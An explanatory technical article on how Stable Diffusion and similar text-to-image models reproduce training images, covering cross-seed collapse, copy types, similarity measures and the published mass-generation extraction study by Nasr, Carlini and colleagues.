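# Mode collapse and copied training images in text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion

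## How a prompt and a random seed become a picture

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Researchers who study copying have mostly used Stable Diffusion, which the CompVis group at LMU Munich and its partners released in 2022, because its developers published the model's weights and named its training set. Like similar models, Stable Diffusion also uses a random number, and changing that number should produce a new picture from the same prompt. For some prompts, however, every random number leads to nearly the same picture, which may well be a copy of a training image, sometimes a private or copyrighted one.

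### From noise to picture

The central part of Stable Diffusion is a neural network that removes noise. Diffusion models are "nothing more than image denoisers", as Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, put it. During training, the program takes a clean image x, picks a time-step t at random and mixes in noise ε, a random value for every entry of the image:

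noisy image = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The values a_t are the noise schedule. They start at 1, where the image is intact, and fall to 0, where only noise remains. The network receives the noisy image and the time-step and outputs an estimate of the noise ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and ε.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. At each step the network estimates the noise, and a small routine called the scheduler uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner image, which becomes the input to the next step. A single large step would produce a blur, because many different images are compatible with pure noise, and a network trained to minimise squared error can at best output something like their average. Removing a little noise at a time narrows the possibilities gradually.

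Stable Diffusion runs this loop on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) because training the strongest models on pixels took hundreds of GPU days. A separate network shrinks height and width by a factor of eight, so a 512 × 512 pixel image with three colour channels becomes a 64 × 64 latent with four channels, which has 48 times fewer numbers. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

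The seed is a whole number that initialises a random number generator, which fills the first latent with noise at the start of the loop. (Some schedulers also add fresh noise at each step, usually from the same generator.) In *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the finished picture as a function of the starting noise and the encoded prompt. If both stay the same, along with the settings, the picture should stay the same too. In practice it may differ slightly. According to *Reproducibility*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used diffusion library, CPUs and GPUs generate random numbers differently, and even an identical seed does not guarantee an identical picture. Changing the seed by just 1 gives a completely different result, apart from what the shared prompt imposes (McCormick, 2023).

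The same prompt can produce different pictures because it leaves many details open. For example, "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" doesn't specify the colour of the horse, the direction of travel or the landscape. The starting noise contains chance patterns, such as a slightly darker patch on the left, which shift the network's first estimate towards some of the possible pictures and away from others. Each later step builds on that estimate, so different starting noise can lead to a different picture.

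### From prompt to numbers

The denoising network cannot use words directly, so a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a text encoder turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of image and text networks that OpenAI trained to predict whether an image and a text belong together (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The makers of Stable Diffusion kept this encoder's weights fixed while they trained the denoising network.

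The encoder's input always has 77 positions. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) divides them into a start marker, the tokens of the prompt, an end marker and padding. The tokenizer cuts prompts that are too long and pads those that are too short. If each word of the astronaut prompt is one token, its eight tokens and the two markers leave 67 positions for padding. Version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion pads by repeating the end marker, and version 2.1 uses the token for an exclamation mark. Long prompts are also a problem because CLIP learned mostly from short captions. *Long-CLIP* (2024) puts its effective length at only about 20 tokens.

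CLIP's training directly optimises only the text embedding at the end marker. The encoder processes text from left to right, so this embedding can contain information from the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion nevertheless passes all 77 embeddings, including those of the padding, to the denoising network.

Padding makes inputs equal in length so that a computer can process them more efficiently in batches. Language models mask it so that it doesn't affect the result. Text-to-image models generally do not, and *Padding Tone* (2025) examined the consequences in six of them by replacing the padding embeddings with ones that contained no information from the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2 and XL made practically no use of the padding. In the newer Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text encoder put little information into the padding, but the denoising network stored visual information there and used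 it later. The experiments did not cover Stable Diffusion 1.4, in which padding plays a part in copying.

The text influences the picture through cross-attention. For each patch of the latent, the network computes 77 weights, one per text embedding, according to how well the patch and embedding match. It then mixes the embeddings in those proportions and adds the result to the patch, so different parts of the prompt can affect different regions.

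### Guidance and the cost of a picture

Cross-attention alone tends to give pictures that follow the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed to replace an older method that needed a separate image classifier. At each step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The program combines them:

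guided prediction = unconditional prediction + w · (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

The difference in the brackets is the prompt's contribution, and w multiplies it. At w = 0 the prompt has no influence, and at w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction. A common setting is 7.5. If the unconditional prediction for one entry of the latent is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.3, the guided value at that setting is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, far above both. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a w that is smaller by one, which can confuse comparisons between papers. They also describe guidance as improving individual pictures while reducing the variety among them.

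This requires the network to learn to work without a prompt. For versions 1.3 and 1.4, the developers therefore dropped the text from 10% of the training examples, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*.

Guidance also doubles the computation. At 50 steps, one query (a request for one complete picture) takes 50 network evaluations without guidance and 100 with it. The code in Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers* stacks both inputs and calls the network only once per step, but each call still processes two latents. The number of steps is adjustable, and that tutorial uses 25, so a guided picture takes 50 evaluations. Studies that count queries can therefore differ by a factor of 100 from studies that count network evaluations for the same work.

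### The training set

CompVis trained Stable Diffusion on LAION, a family of datasets that a German non-profit of the same name compiled from the web. Each entry pairs an image with its alt text, the short description that web pages attach to images. Training began with the whole English part, which has more than two billion pairs, and continued on smaller selections filtered by resolution and predicted visual appeal.

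The same film poster or product photograph can appear on thousands of web pages, and each page can add another image-caption pair to the training data. CompVis took no additional measures to remove duplicates, and it reports "some degree of memorization" of duplicated images in its model card.

The number of duplicates found depends on the search method. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built a cleaner dataset largely from LAION and a similar collection, COYO. After filtering images for size and visual appeal, they compared web addresses and a compact fingerprint of each image, and removed about 19.7 million duplicates within individual sources and 1.94 million more across sources. A copy-detection network then found another 5.22 million, including crops, mirror images and colour-shifted versions that the fingerprints had missed. Comparing files byte by byte would have found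 far fewer duplicates.

### What "collapse" refers to

The term mode collapse comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator succeeds whenever its images pass as real, so it can do well with a handful of convincing images, and the objective doesn't directly penalize it for leaving out other kinds. A mode is a peak in the distribution of the data, roughly a cluster of similar images, and a collapsed GAN fails to produce images from many of these clusters.

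Diffusion training teaches a model to reconstruct every training image, so neglecting a whole type of image raises the error. Rombach and colleagues wrote in 2021 that diffusion models, being likelihood-based, do not exhibit the mode collapse of GANs. This is a reasonable expectation for a model's output as a whole, but it implies little about the output for any single prompt. Researchers have since used "collapse" for several things that need separate names.

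In its original sense, mode collapse means that a model fails to produce some of the types of image in the data. *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a loss of diversity and coverage relative to the data, and uses entropy as a rough measure of it. If the data contain ten equally common types of image, the entropy is log 10. A model that produces only three of them can reach log 3 at most. Detecting the loss requires comparing a large sample of output with the data.

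In *cross-seed collapse*, the same prompt produces nearly identical pictures even when the seed changes. Huang and colleagues call this "collapsed generation". Anyone who can prompt the model can check for it by comparing the pictures with one another, without access to the training data.

*Memorization* means that the model has retained a training image closely enough to generate a near-copy. Generated pictures that resemble one another may suggest memorization, but only a comparison with the training image can confirm it.

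These faults often overlap, but each can occur without the others. A model can cover every type of image in its data and still return one picture for a particular prompt. A prompt can produce similar pictures across seeds without any of them resembling a training image. A model can also copy a training image under some seeds but not others. Kim and No found this with some prompts on a standard list of memorized cases, and left those prompts out of their main analysis.

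### Measuring likeness

All of this depends on deciding when two pictures are "nearly the same", and the four usual measures answer different questions.

Pixel distance is the simplest. Nasr and colleagues subtract the two images value by value, square the differences, average them and take the root:

distance(a, b) = √( Σ (a_i − b_i)² / d )

where d is the number of values. The result lies between 0 and 1. One copy that they recovered, a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, had a distance of 0.031 from its original, while a generated portrait of Barack Obama that they did not count as a copy was more than 0.3 from every training image. The measure goes wrong when large plain areas dominate. Many unrelated pictures came out as similar merely because they shared a grey background. Nasr and colleagues therefore cut each picture into 16 tiles and took the largest distance between corresponding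 tiles, so that a matching background could no longer hide a different subject.

Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) built the network behind the SSCD score for content moderation and describe it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. They count two images as copies only if both derive from the same two-dimensional source, so two separate photographs of one building don't count. The network is trained to give similar descriptors (vectors) to an image and its edited versions, such as those cropped, blurred, mirrored or overlaid with text or emoji, and different descriptors to other images. The score is the cosine similarity of two images' descriptors, and a perfect match scores 1.

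It is hard to choose the similarity score above which an image counts as memorized. Kim and No use 0.5. Aubin and colleagues used 0.75, which the network's developers recommend for 90% precision, and found on inspection that pairs below it were related but visibly different images. A threshold of 0.5 is the cautious choice for testing a remedy, since it counts more pictures as copies, but it is rather lax as proof that copying occurred. No fixed value suits every subject. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.85 because all the images show embryos and look much alike.

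The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it for judging image captions. The score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the text, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by 2.5. Many studies of image generation leave out the multiplication, so their scores for good matches are around 0.3. A high score is not evidence of originality, because a copied training image may fit its caption very well. The score is also unreliable for long prompts. CLIP cuts the text off at 77 tokens, and Aubin and colleagues found that the score correlated poorly with human judgement on detailed captions.

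LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two pictures are, so a lower value means they are more alike. It passes both pictures through a network trained on image recognition and compares the internal activations at each position, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. This makes it less sensitive than pixel distance to small differences in texture. But because it compares corresponding positions, a mirrored copy can score as very different from the original. Researchers also measure variety by averaging LPIPS between pictures from several seeds, though a high average can also come from distorted pictures, since they differ from one another too.

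## The forms that copied training images take

To use a similarity score, researchers must decide which training image to compare a generated picture with and whether the whole picture has to match. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, divided copies into three types based on these two choices, after finding them with a method that needs only one denoising step. Most later studies use Webster's labels and list of prompts.

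### Exact and retrieval copies

An *exact copy* matches the training image whose caption corresponds to the prompt. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz mentioned earlier is close to an exact copy. The prompt was "Ann Graham Lotz", and the training image's caption was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". The distance between the two pictures is 0.031, only slightly more than the 0.02 that heavy JPEG compression adds to an image on average, according to Nasr and colleagues.

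To label a caption c and its image x, Webster generates pictures from several seeds r_1, r_2 and so on, and keeps the smallest distance:

D_exact(x, c) = min over j of ‖x − Gen(c, r_j)‖²

Gen(c, r_j) is the picture the model generates from caption c and seed r_j. If the result is below 0.12, the image counts as copied. Webster takes the minimum over seeds because some prompts produce the copy only after a few seeds. One match is therefore enough for the label, which doesn't measure how often the copy appears.

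It is unclear whether Webster's threshold of 0.12 applies to the mean squared error or to its square root. Webster describes the distance as a mean squared error and the threshold as slightly more relaxed than the 0.15 that Nasr and colleagues chose, but they took the square root of the mean squared error. If 0.12 is a mean squared error, it becomes √0.12 ≈ 0.35 on their scale, which is far more lenient than 0.15. If 0.12 is already the root, it is stricter than 0.15, which contradicts Webster's description. Webster also removed false matches by hand, so the labels depend on inspection as well as on the threshold.

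A *retrieval copy* matches a training image that belongs to a different caption. For instance, the caption of one film poster might produce the poster of another film. The exact-copy rule misses this because it compares the output only with the caption's own image. Webster noticed that some prompts behaved like prompts that produce exact copies, although their output looked nothing like the expected image. To find the source, Webster searched LAION for the images whose CLIP embeddings were closest to that of the generated image, then applied the same pixel comparison to them.

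### Template copies

A *template copy* matches a training image except in a fixed region. The standard example comes from Shaw Floors, a flooring brand with a large number of product photographs in LAION. Many show the same furnished room with different carpets. The captions consist of product names, colours and codes, such as "Shaw Floors SFA Timeless Appeal III 12' Country Haze 00307_Q4314". Given such a caption, Stable Diffusion generates the same room, but the carpet may be a different colour from the one in the photograph with that caption.

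Images of wall murals can be copied in a similar way. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, took the prompt "Walter White Wall Mural" from a collection of prompts written by real users. They traced Stable Diffusion 1.4's output to a shop's photograph of a mural with oranges on a white background. The output showed a different motif on the wall but copied the scene around it from the photograph.

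Webster's rule for these cases adds a search and a mask:

D_template(x, c, m) = min over j and k of ‖m ⊙ (NN_k(Gen(c, r_j)) − Gen(c, r_j))‖²

NN_k is the k-th nearest training image to the generated picture, again by CLIP embedding. The mask m is 1 where the two pictures must match and 0 where they may differ, and ⊙ multiplies the mask by the difference between the pictures, pixel by pixel. Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* that the masks come from the training data. A program compares near-duplicate training images and marks the regions that are the same in all of them.

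A made-up example shows why the mask is necessary. Suppose that the carpet fills 40% of the picture. It is navy in the caption's training image, with pixel values of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cream in the generated picture, with values of about 0.8. Everything else differs by only 0.02 per pixel. The mean squared error is

0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.02² ≈ 0.144

The error is above the exact-copy rule's limit of 0.12, so the rule misses a picture whose sofa, window and lamp all come from the photograph. Masking out the carpet leaves only the second term, and the error falls to 0.00024. If the training data also contained the same room with a matching cream carpet, the search alone would identify the picture as a retrieval copy. The mask is needed when the carpet matches none of the photographs found.

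Template copies also make it unclear which training image a prompt has "memorized". *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) examined this for Stable Diffusion 2, using a list of 219 prompts that goes back to Webster. The researchers recovered the source images of 197 prompts by matching captions, and merging near-duplicates left 164 distinct images. When they compared the outputs with each prompt's own image, their test confirmed none of the 164 as memorized. The median similarity was 0.030, below the baseline of 0.058. But the 164 images form 56 families, the largest of which consists of 65 pictures of one room with different floorings. A prompt reproduces the room that the family shares, so a test that looks for the flooring in one particular picture does not detect the copying.

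For the same reason, the number of prompts on a list is a poor measure of the number of copied pictures. Webster originally reported 71 exact, 37 retrieval and 45 template copies for Stable Diffusion 1. In Webster's released list of prompts for version 1.4, Kim and No count 86 exact, 30 retrieval and 219 template cases. (They give the total as 345, but these figures add up to 335.) *From Modes to Memories* (2026) started from the exact and template cases for this version and removed duplicates and mismatched image-caption pairs, which left only 70 exact and 24 template examples. The labels also describe results under Webster's settings, so *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) scored the prompts again with SSCD for its own models and samplers.

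### Where the labelling rules fail

Both rules compare pixels at the same position, so a small shift can hide an obvious copy. Webster shows several generated images that received no label even though they are slightly recropped, rescaled or distorted versions of a training image. Cropping is a built-in problem with Stable Diffusion because its training used a random square crop of every image that wasn't square. Nasr and colleagues point out that a proper check would have to try every possible alignment.

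Other copies narrowly miss the threshold. One picture from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, differed from its training image by slightly more than the threshold allowed, although the model produced it with little or no variation. Nasr and colleagues set their own limit at 0.15, then looked through the 1,000 most suspicious pictures and found 13 further near-copies that the limit had excluded.

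Plain backgrounds and similar textures cause the opposite error, in which different images are counted as copies. Webster therefore excluded pictures with all-white backgrounds or textures when selecting template copies. The effect is even stronger with very small images. Nasr and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and even with a limit of only 0.05, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies or green landscapes.

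They solved this by asking whether the nearest training image is unusually near:

relative distance = distance to the nearest image / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest images)

One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other skies in the training set were about as close. Another generated picture was 0.07 from its nearest training image, while almost all the others were more than 0.2 away. The second picture is the real copy despite its larger distance, and the ratio of the nearest distance to the others reflects this. This ratio would be less suitable for the Shaw Floors pictures, because if 50 training images show the same room, they are all close to the generated picture and the nearest one no longer stands out.

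### Partial copies

In a template copy, most of the picture usually comes from the training data, but the copied part of an image can also be much smaller. In *JaRS*, Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026) mention a product in the foreground, the layout of an interior and a watermark as typical cases, with new content in the rest of the image. Webster frequently saw patches that appeared unchanged but in different places, which Somepalli and colleagues (2023) had already described in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*. A fixed mask cannot detect these patches, because the copied object may be on the left in one picture and on the right in the next.

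Yarkoni and colleagues found even weaker traces in Stable Diffusion 3.5: isolated elements, altered fragments and blends of several structures. One distorted output still contained a person in a characteristic pose, and they matched it to a template they knew from version 1.4. Such a match is weak evidence of copying, because two photographs can share a pose by chance.

A similarity score for the whole image tends to miss small copies because the new content dilutes the match. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that existing detection methods did significantly worse on partial copies than on complete ones. Their method maps the copied region using cross-attention weights from the last denoising step, when copied patches give unusually high weight to the prompt's end marker.

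Kim and Lee instead examine how the network responds to small changes in its noisy input. If it has memorized a region, it outputs the stored values there despite these changes. For each pixel, they estimate how strongly the output depends on the input at the same position, and a value near 0 suggests copying. However, plain areas also give values near 0. To denoise a 100-pixel patch of clear sky, the network can average the pixels, so each output pixel depends on its own input with a weight of only 1/100. Kim and Lee therefore repeat the measurement with an empty prompt and subtract the result, which cancels the effect of plain areas.

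Mahajan and colleagues avoid the second measurement by adding up the weights of all the input pixels. The sum is 100 × 1/100 = 1 for the sky and close to 0 for a stored region.

Kim and Lee tested their maps against Webster's masks. They divided the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover, so a perfect score is 1. For template copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4, marking the entire picture scores 0.560. The measurement without subtraction scored 0.586, the attention map 0.751 and the measurement with subtraction 0.899. In version 2.1, the attention map and the measurement with subtraction were almost equal, at 0.933 and 0.943. Kim and Lee attribute this partly to the test prompts, about 85% of which begin with "Shaw Floors" and often produce visually simple floors. Mahajan and colleagues added a step that first decides whether a picture contains any copied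 content. Their method beat the earlier subtraction-based methods in eight of ten settings, by up to 6.9 percentage points on Stable Diffusion.

All three methods need white-box access. They show only where a picture is suspiciously rigid, so identifying the source still requires searching the training data.

### Foreground and background copies

The term "template copy" covers cases of very different seriousness. A model that reuses a colour scheme in the background does less harm than one that reuses a copyrighted character, even if the character is small. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, developed a measure called FB-Mem to separate them. A segmentation network first divides the generated picture and the training image into foreground and background. The program then computes three similarities, for the whole pictures,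 the foregrounds and the backgrounds, and checks them against a threshold in this order:

- Verbatim memorization: the whole pictures match.
- Foreground memorization: the whole pictures don't match, but the foregrounds do.
- Background memorization: only the backgrounds match.
- Not memorized: none of the three similarities reaches the threshold.

If the foreground takes up less than 3% or more than 97% of the picture, the segmentation may have failed, so the program uses the entire generated picture in place of the nearly empty part.

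FB-Mem measures similarity with MS-SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure at several resolutions. To choose the measure, Di and colleagues labelled 1,500 pictures from 300 prompts by hand and compared each with 498 known training images. MS-SSIM distinguished verbatim from template copies with 91.3% accuracy, against 83.1% for SSCD, which can give a low score to nearly identical pictures that differ in one small region. SSCD was better at distinguishing template copies from new pictures. It detected 99.3% of the template copies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while MS-SSIM detected 85.6%. Speed also influenced the choice, since comparing one picture with 500 training images took 24 seconds with MS-SSIM and more than five minutes with SSCD. Because MS-SSIM compares the same positions in both pictures, FB-Mem probably misses copied objects that have moved.

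Di and colleagues then generated five pictures for each of Webster's 500 prompts and matched every picture to the most similar of the 498 training images. For many prompts, the five pictures matched several different training images. When they generated 20 pictures per prompt, the pictures from a single prompt matched up to 17 different training images. This contradicts the usual assumption that a memorized prompt always produces the same training image.

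In the extended version of the paper, Di and colleagues print 20 pictures for each of six Shaw Floors prompts, with each series starting from the same random seed. The six series are nearly identical and run in the same order. The starting noise apparently determines the picture, and the product name makes hardly any difference, which is the reverse of cross-seed collapse.

The 17 matches may represent far fewer distinct scenes. Many of the 498 images are very similar, such as photographs of one room with different floors, and a slight change in the carpet can decide which of them is the best match. The experiment by Di and colleagues shows that the pictures from one prompt, taken together, can have several sources. They also conclude that individual pictures combine content from several training images, but the experiment can't establish this because it assigns exactly one training image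 to each picture.

Di and colleagues also used FB-Mem to assess three existing remedies, which alter the model's weights by retraining it, switching off neurons or removing connections. Most of them eliminated over 90% of the verbatim copies and much of the background copying, but foreground copies persisted. To compare the methods, the researchers gave 2 points when a verbatim copy disappeared completely, 1.5 when only the background remained and 0.5 when the foreground remained. The existing methods averaged between 0.67 and 0.79 points per picture. A new version, which switches off neurons for a whole group of similar prompts, scored 0.83. The points are based on a judgement about harm, so a different weighting could change the ranking.

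Copying can also produce a picture that doesn't match its prompt. For the prompt "Foyer painted in WHITE", the model returned a foyer in blue or green tones. But Di and colleagues consider some copying useful, such as when a user asks for a public-domain work and gets an accurate reproduction.

### Recognisable people and the limits of the definitions

The generated portrait of Barack Obama mentioned earlier is clearly recognisable, but none of the definitions above treats it as a copy. Nasr and colleagues did not count it because even the closest training images were too different. The model was trained on many photographs of Obama and can produce a new one with a different combination of pose, expression and lighting. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines copying as preserving the distinctive composition and details of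 one image, beyond the resemblance expected between two pictures of the same subject.

Kim and Lee distinguish two kinds of memorization by what can still vary in the pictures. For example, two models could each produce pictures of 64 × 64 pixels with 64 independent ways to vary. In the first model, these affect the whole picture and change the pose, the shape or the light. Kim and Lee call this concept memorization, which includes celebrities and artistic styles. In the second, all the variation is confined to a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and the other 4,032 pixels stay fixed. They call this verbatim memorization, the only kind their method detects.

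In *Could It Be Generated?*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) give the strictest definition. They require that some prompt leads the model to generate, with significant probability, pictures "exactly alike" the training image. A picture that changes the viewpoint or rearranges the parts does not count. They include the probability because a suitable input can make a diffusion model output any image, even one it has not memorized. They give two reasons for requiring exact likeness. Courts had barely begun to rule on looser imitations, whereas exact copies of private or copyrighted images are clearly unacceptable. And because training rewards the model for reconstructing images pixel by pixel, exact copying can be detected from the model's own prediction errors, without a separate similarity network.

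Critics object that such definitions leave out much of the harm. Kim and Lee argue that reusing part of an image can be enough to violate privacy or copyright. Their argument is convincing for template copies. Under Ma and colleagues' definition, a Shaw Floors room with a new carpet would not count, even though almost everything else in it comes from the company's photograph. Masks and region-by-region comparison can catch such partial copies and still identify a specific source image.

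Portraits are a harder case. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is deliberately conservative and that new, recognisable pictures of a person may still harm the person's privacy. But lowering the threshold enough to include the Obama portrait would also include many unrelated pictures with similar colours and backgrounds. A test for likeness would have to compare faces, and it would not establish copying, since a model can depict a person convincingly without having retained any single photograph.

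## Extraction by mass generation

Copies are rare and the training set is huge, so researchers need a way to find likely copies before they can compare them with their sources. In the best-known search, published in 2023, Carlini et al. generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recovered about a hundred training images.

### Earlier searches

Before releasing its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI tested an internal predecessor for copied training images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company generated pictures for 50,000 training prompts and compared each with the training image paired with that prompt. Staff inspected the closest matches and found a few hundred true copies, almost all of them simple vector graphics.

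In December 2022, Somepalli and colleagues published the first detailed study of copying in Stable Diffusion. They counted content as replicated if an object in the foreground or background "appears identically in a training image", apart from small changes that training introduces, such as cropping or mirroring. To choose a detector, they tested ten image-comparison networks on ten datasets. They built five of the datasets themselves, for instance by pasting an object from one photograph into another.

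Partial copies are a problem for any measure that gives each image a single descriptor. If a generated picture combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another, its descriptor should be close to those of both photographs. But two points close to a third can't be far from each other, so the measure would also rate the two photographs as similar, although they share nothing. Somepalli and colleagues avoided this by splitting each descriptor into chunks and using only the best-matching pair. This variant found slightly more copies in their tests, but they used SSCD for the main search because it was much faster.

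"Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" reports a test in which Stable Diffusion generated one picture from each of 9,000 random captions, drawn from a LAION selection of 12 million images. Each picture was then compared with its nearest image in the selection. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity score above 0.5. None of them matched the image that belonged to the caption; the model had reused objects and backgrounds from other images. For example, when a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", the same sofa from LAION appeared in about 20% of the pictures.

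The 1.88% could be too low or too high. It may be too low because the 12 million images make up less than 0.6% of the training data, and the search missed copies of everything else. The model reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, for instance, but the painting was not among the 12 million images, only in a larger selection. It may be too high because a score above 0.5 does not prove copying, and because LAION captions contain stock phrases closely tied to particular images, which may lead to more copies than ordinary prompts do. *The Null Is the Hard Part* objects more generally that such rates come without an error bar. In one of its experiments, a test that ranked each image against random ones flagged 596 of 2,365 non-memorized images as memorized. A picture generated from a caption tends to resemble that caption's image anyway, because both show the same subject.

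Nasr and colleagues looked for near-exact copies of whole images, a stricter standard than the one used in this earlier work. Somepalli and colleagues did require identical objects, though, and set style aside as too subjective, so it is a little unfair of Nasr and colleagues to describe the earlier work as mainly about semantic similarity, or "style copying".

### What counts as extraction

Nasr and colleagues call a training image extractable if an efficient procedure that isn't given the image can use the model to produce a picture within a distance δ of it, as measured by ℓ. They used the pixel distance described earlier for ℓ and set δ = 0.15.

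The procedure must not receive the image, because a suitable input can make a model output any image, even one it has not memorized.

Their second definition, *(k, ℓ, δ)-eidetic memorization*, also counts near-duplicates. An extractable image meets it if at most k training images lie within δ of the image. Cases with a smaller k are more serious, because a photograph that appears once in the data may be private, while it is unsurprising for a model to retain a logo that appears thousands of times. The idea comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), where k is the number of training documents that contain a given text. If a phrase appears ten times on one web page and nowhere else, k is still 1.

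The main experiment assumes black-box access, so the attacker can submit any prompt but can't choose the seed or look inside the model. The attacker also knows the captions of some training images, which is a strong assumption. Nasr and colleagues defend it as a way to study the worst case and present the method mainly as a tool for measuring leakage. They add that captions might be easy to guess in some sensitive settings, such as medical images with labels in a standard format.

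### Choosing captions and generating pictures

The researchers began with images that occur many times in the training data, because earlier work suggested that a model is far more likely to memorize these. Finding near-duplicates by comparing pixels took too much computation. They put the training set at 160 million images, far fewer than the two billion image-caption pairs on which training began, but even this gives almost 13 quadrillion pairs of images to compare. Each image has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values. They instead compared CLIP embeddings, which represent each image with 512 numbers, about 1,500 times fewer, and counted two images as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity was high.

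They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, using a different random seed every time. To save computation, they used a sampler that takes fewer but larger denoising steps, which was about ten times faster but reduced picture quality somewhat.

### Agreement between seeds as evidence

An attacker with black-box access has no training images to compare with, so the evidence of copying has to come from the generated images. A caption such as "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz" doesn't specify the pose, lighting or crop, so these depend on the starting noise and normally differ from seed to seed. If several seeds produce the same pose, lighting and crop, the network has most likely memorized an image with those details.

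A single matching pair is weak evidence, because 500 pictures form 124,750 pairs. Even if two unrelated pictures passed as near-identical only once in 100,000 comparisons (a made-up rate), the average prompt would produce more than one false match. Nasr and colleagues therefore built a graph linking any two pictures that were nearly identical. They flagged a prompt if its graph contained a *clique* of at least 10 pictures, a group in which every picture is linked to every other. Such a group requires at least 45 matches. It also rules out chains in which the first picture resembles the second and the second resembles the third, but the first and third look different. They chose 10 by hand to keep false alarms acceptably low.

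The test requires only ten of the 500 pictures (2%) to match, so it can flag a prompt without complete cross-seed collapse. But if a prompt produces a copy of a training image only 1% of the time, the expected number of copies is five, and the test will usually miss them.

To keep shared grey backgrounds from counting as matches, the researchers used the tiled distance described earlier, which is the largest distance between any of the 16 pairs of corresponding tiles. Suppose that two pictures are the same except in one tile, where the distance is 0.4. Over the whole picture, the 15 matching tiles dilute the difference:

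√(0.4² / 16) = 0.1

This would fall below a limit of 0.15, but the tiled distance of 0.4 would not. Two pictures have a small tiled distance only if they are similar everywhere.

The tile comparison also makes template copies harder to find. If the model keeps generating the same furnished room but changes the carpet from seed to seed, the tiles showing the carpet differ, so the pictures aren't linked. The method works best for images that the model copies whole.

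### The images recovered

Nasr and colleagues sorted the flagged groups by the average distance between their pictures, tightest first. They then compared the groups with the real training images, which they used only for this check. For the comparison they returned to the ordinary pixel distance, and 94 images met the limit of 0.15. Inspection confirmed that all 94 were near-copies.

The 94 near-copies within the limit and the 13 above it add up to 107, the total given in the version published at the USENIX Security conference. The preprint by Nasr and colleagues gives the same two counts but a wrong total of 109. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeat the wrong total in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* when describing what they call the "canonical extraction attack".

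The ranking was very reliable at the top, where the researchers could identify 50 memorized images with no false positives. Even when the list was long enough to include every copy they found, more than half of the flagged images were real copies. These figures don't measure how many copies the method missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

Most of the recovered images (58%) were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Products for sale made up 17% and logos or posters 14%, and the rest were other art and graphics. About 35% had an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use. Another 61% had no notice of their own, though the general terms of the website they came from may protect them. Several had a Creative Commons licence that requires credit to the author, which a generated copy doesn't provide.

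All these images were already public, so the experiment exposed nothing new. The concern is with models trained on sensitive data. Eric Wallace, one of the researchers, gave the example of synthetic X-rays in an interview for Gizmodo's *Researchers Prove AI Art Generators Can Simply Copy Existing Images*. Because copying is rare, someone could publish a dataset of them without noticing that it contained a real patient's scan.

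### Why the rate does not apply to the whole training set

Gizmodo reported a memorization rate of 0.03%, or 107 images from 350,000 captions. Extrapolating this rate to all 160 million images, which would give about 49,000 copies, is unjustified because the researchers selected the captions whose images were the most duplicated. The rate for other images is probably much lower.

The model may have memorized more than 107 images. The search covered less than 1% of the training images, used one caption for each, and could miss copies that appeared with only a few seeds or had a region that varied between generations.

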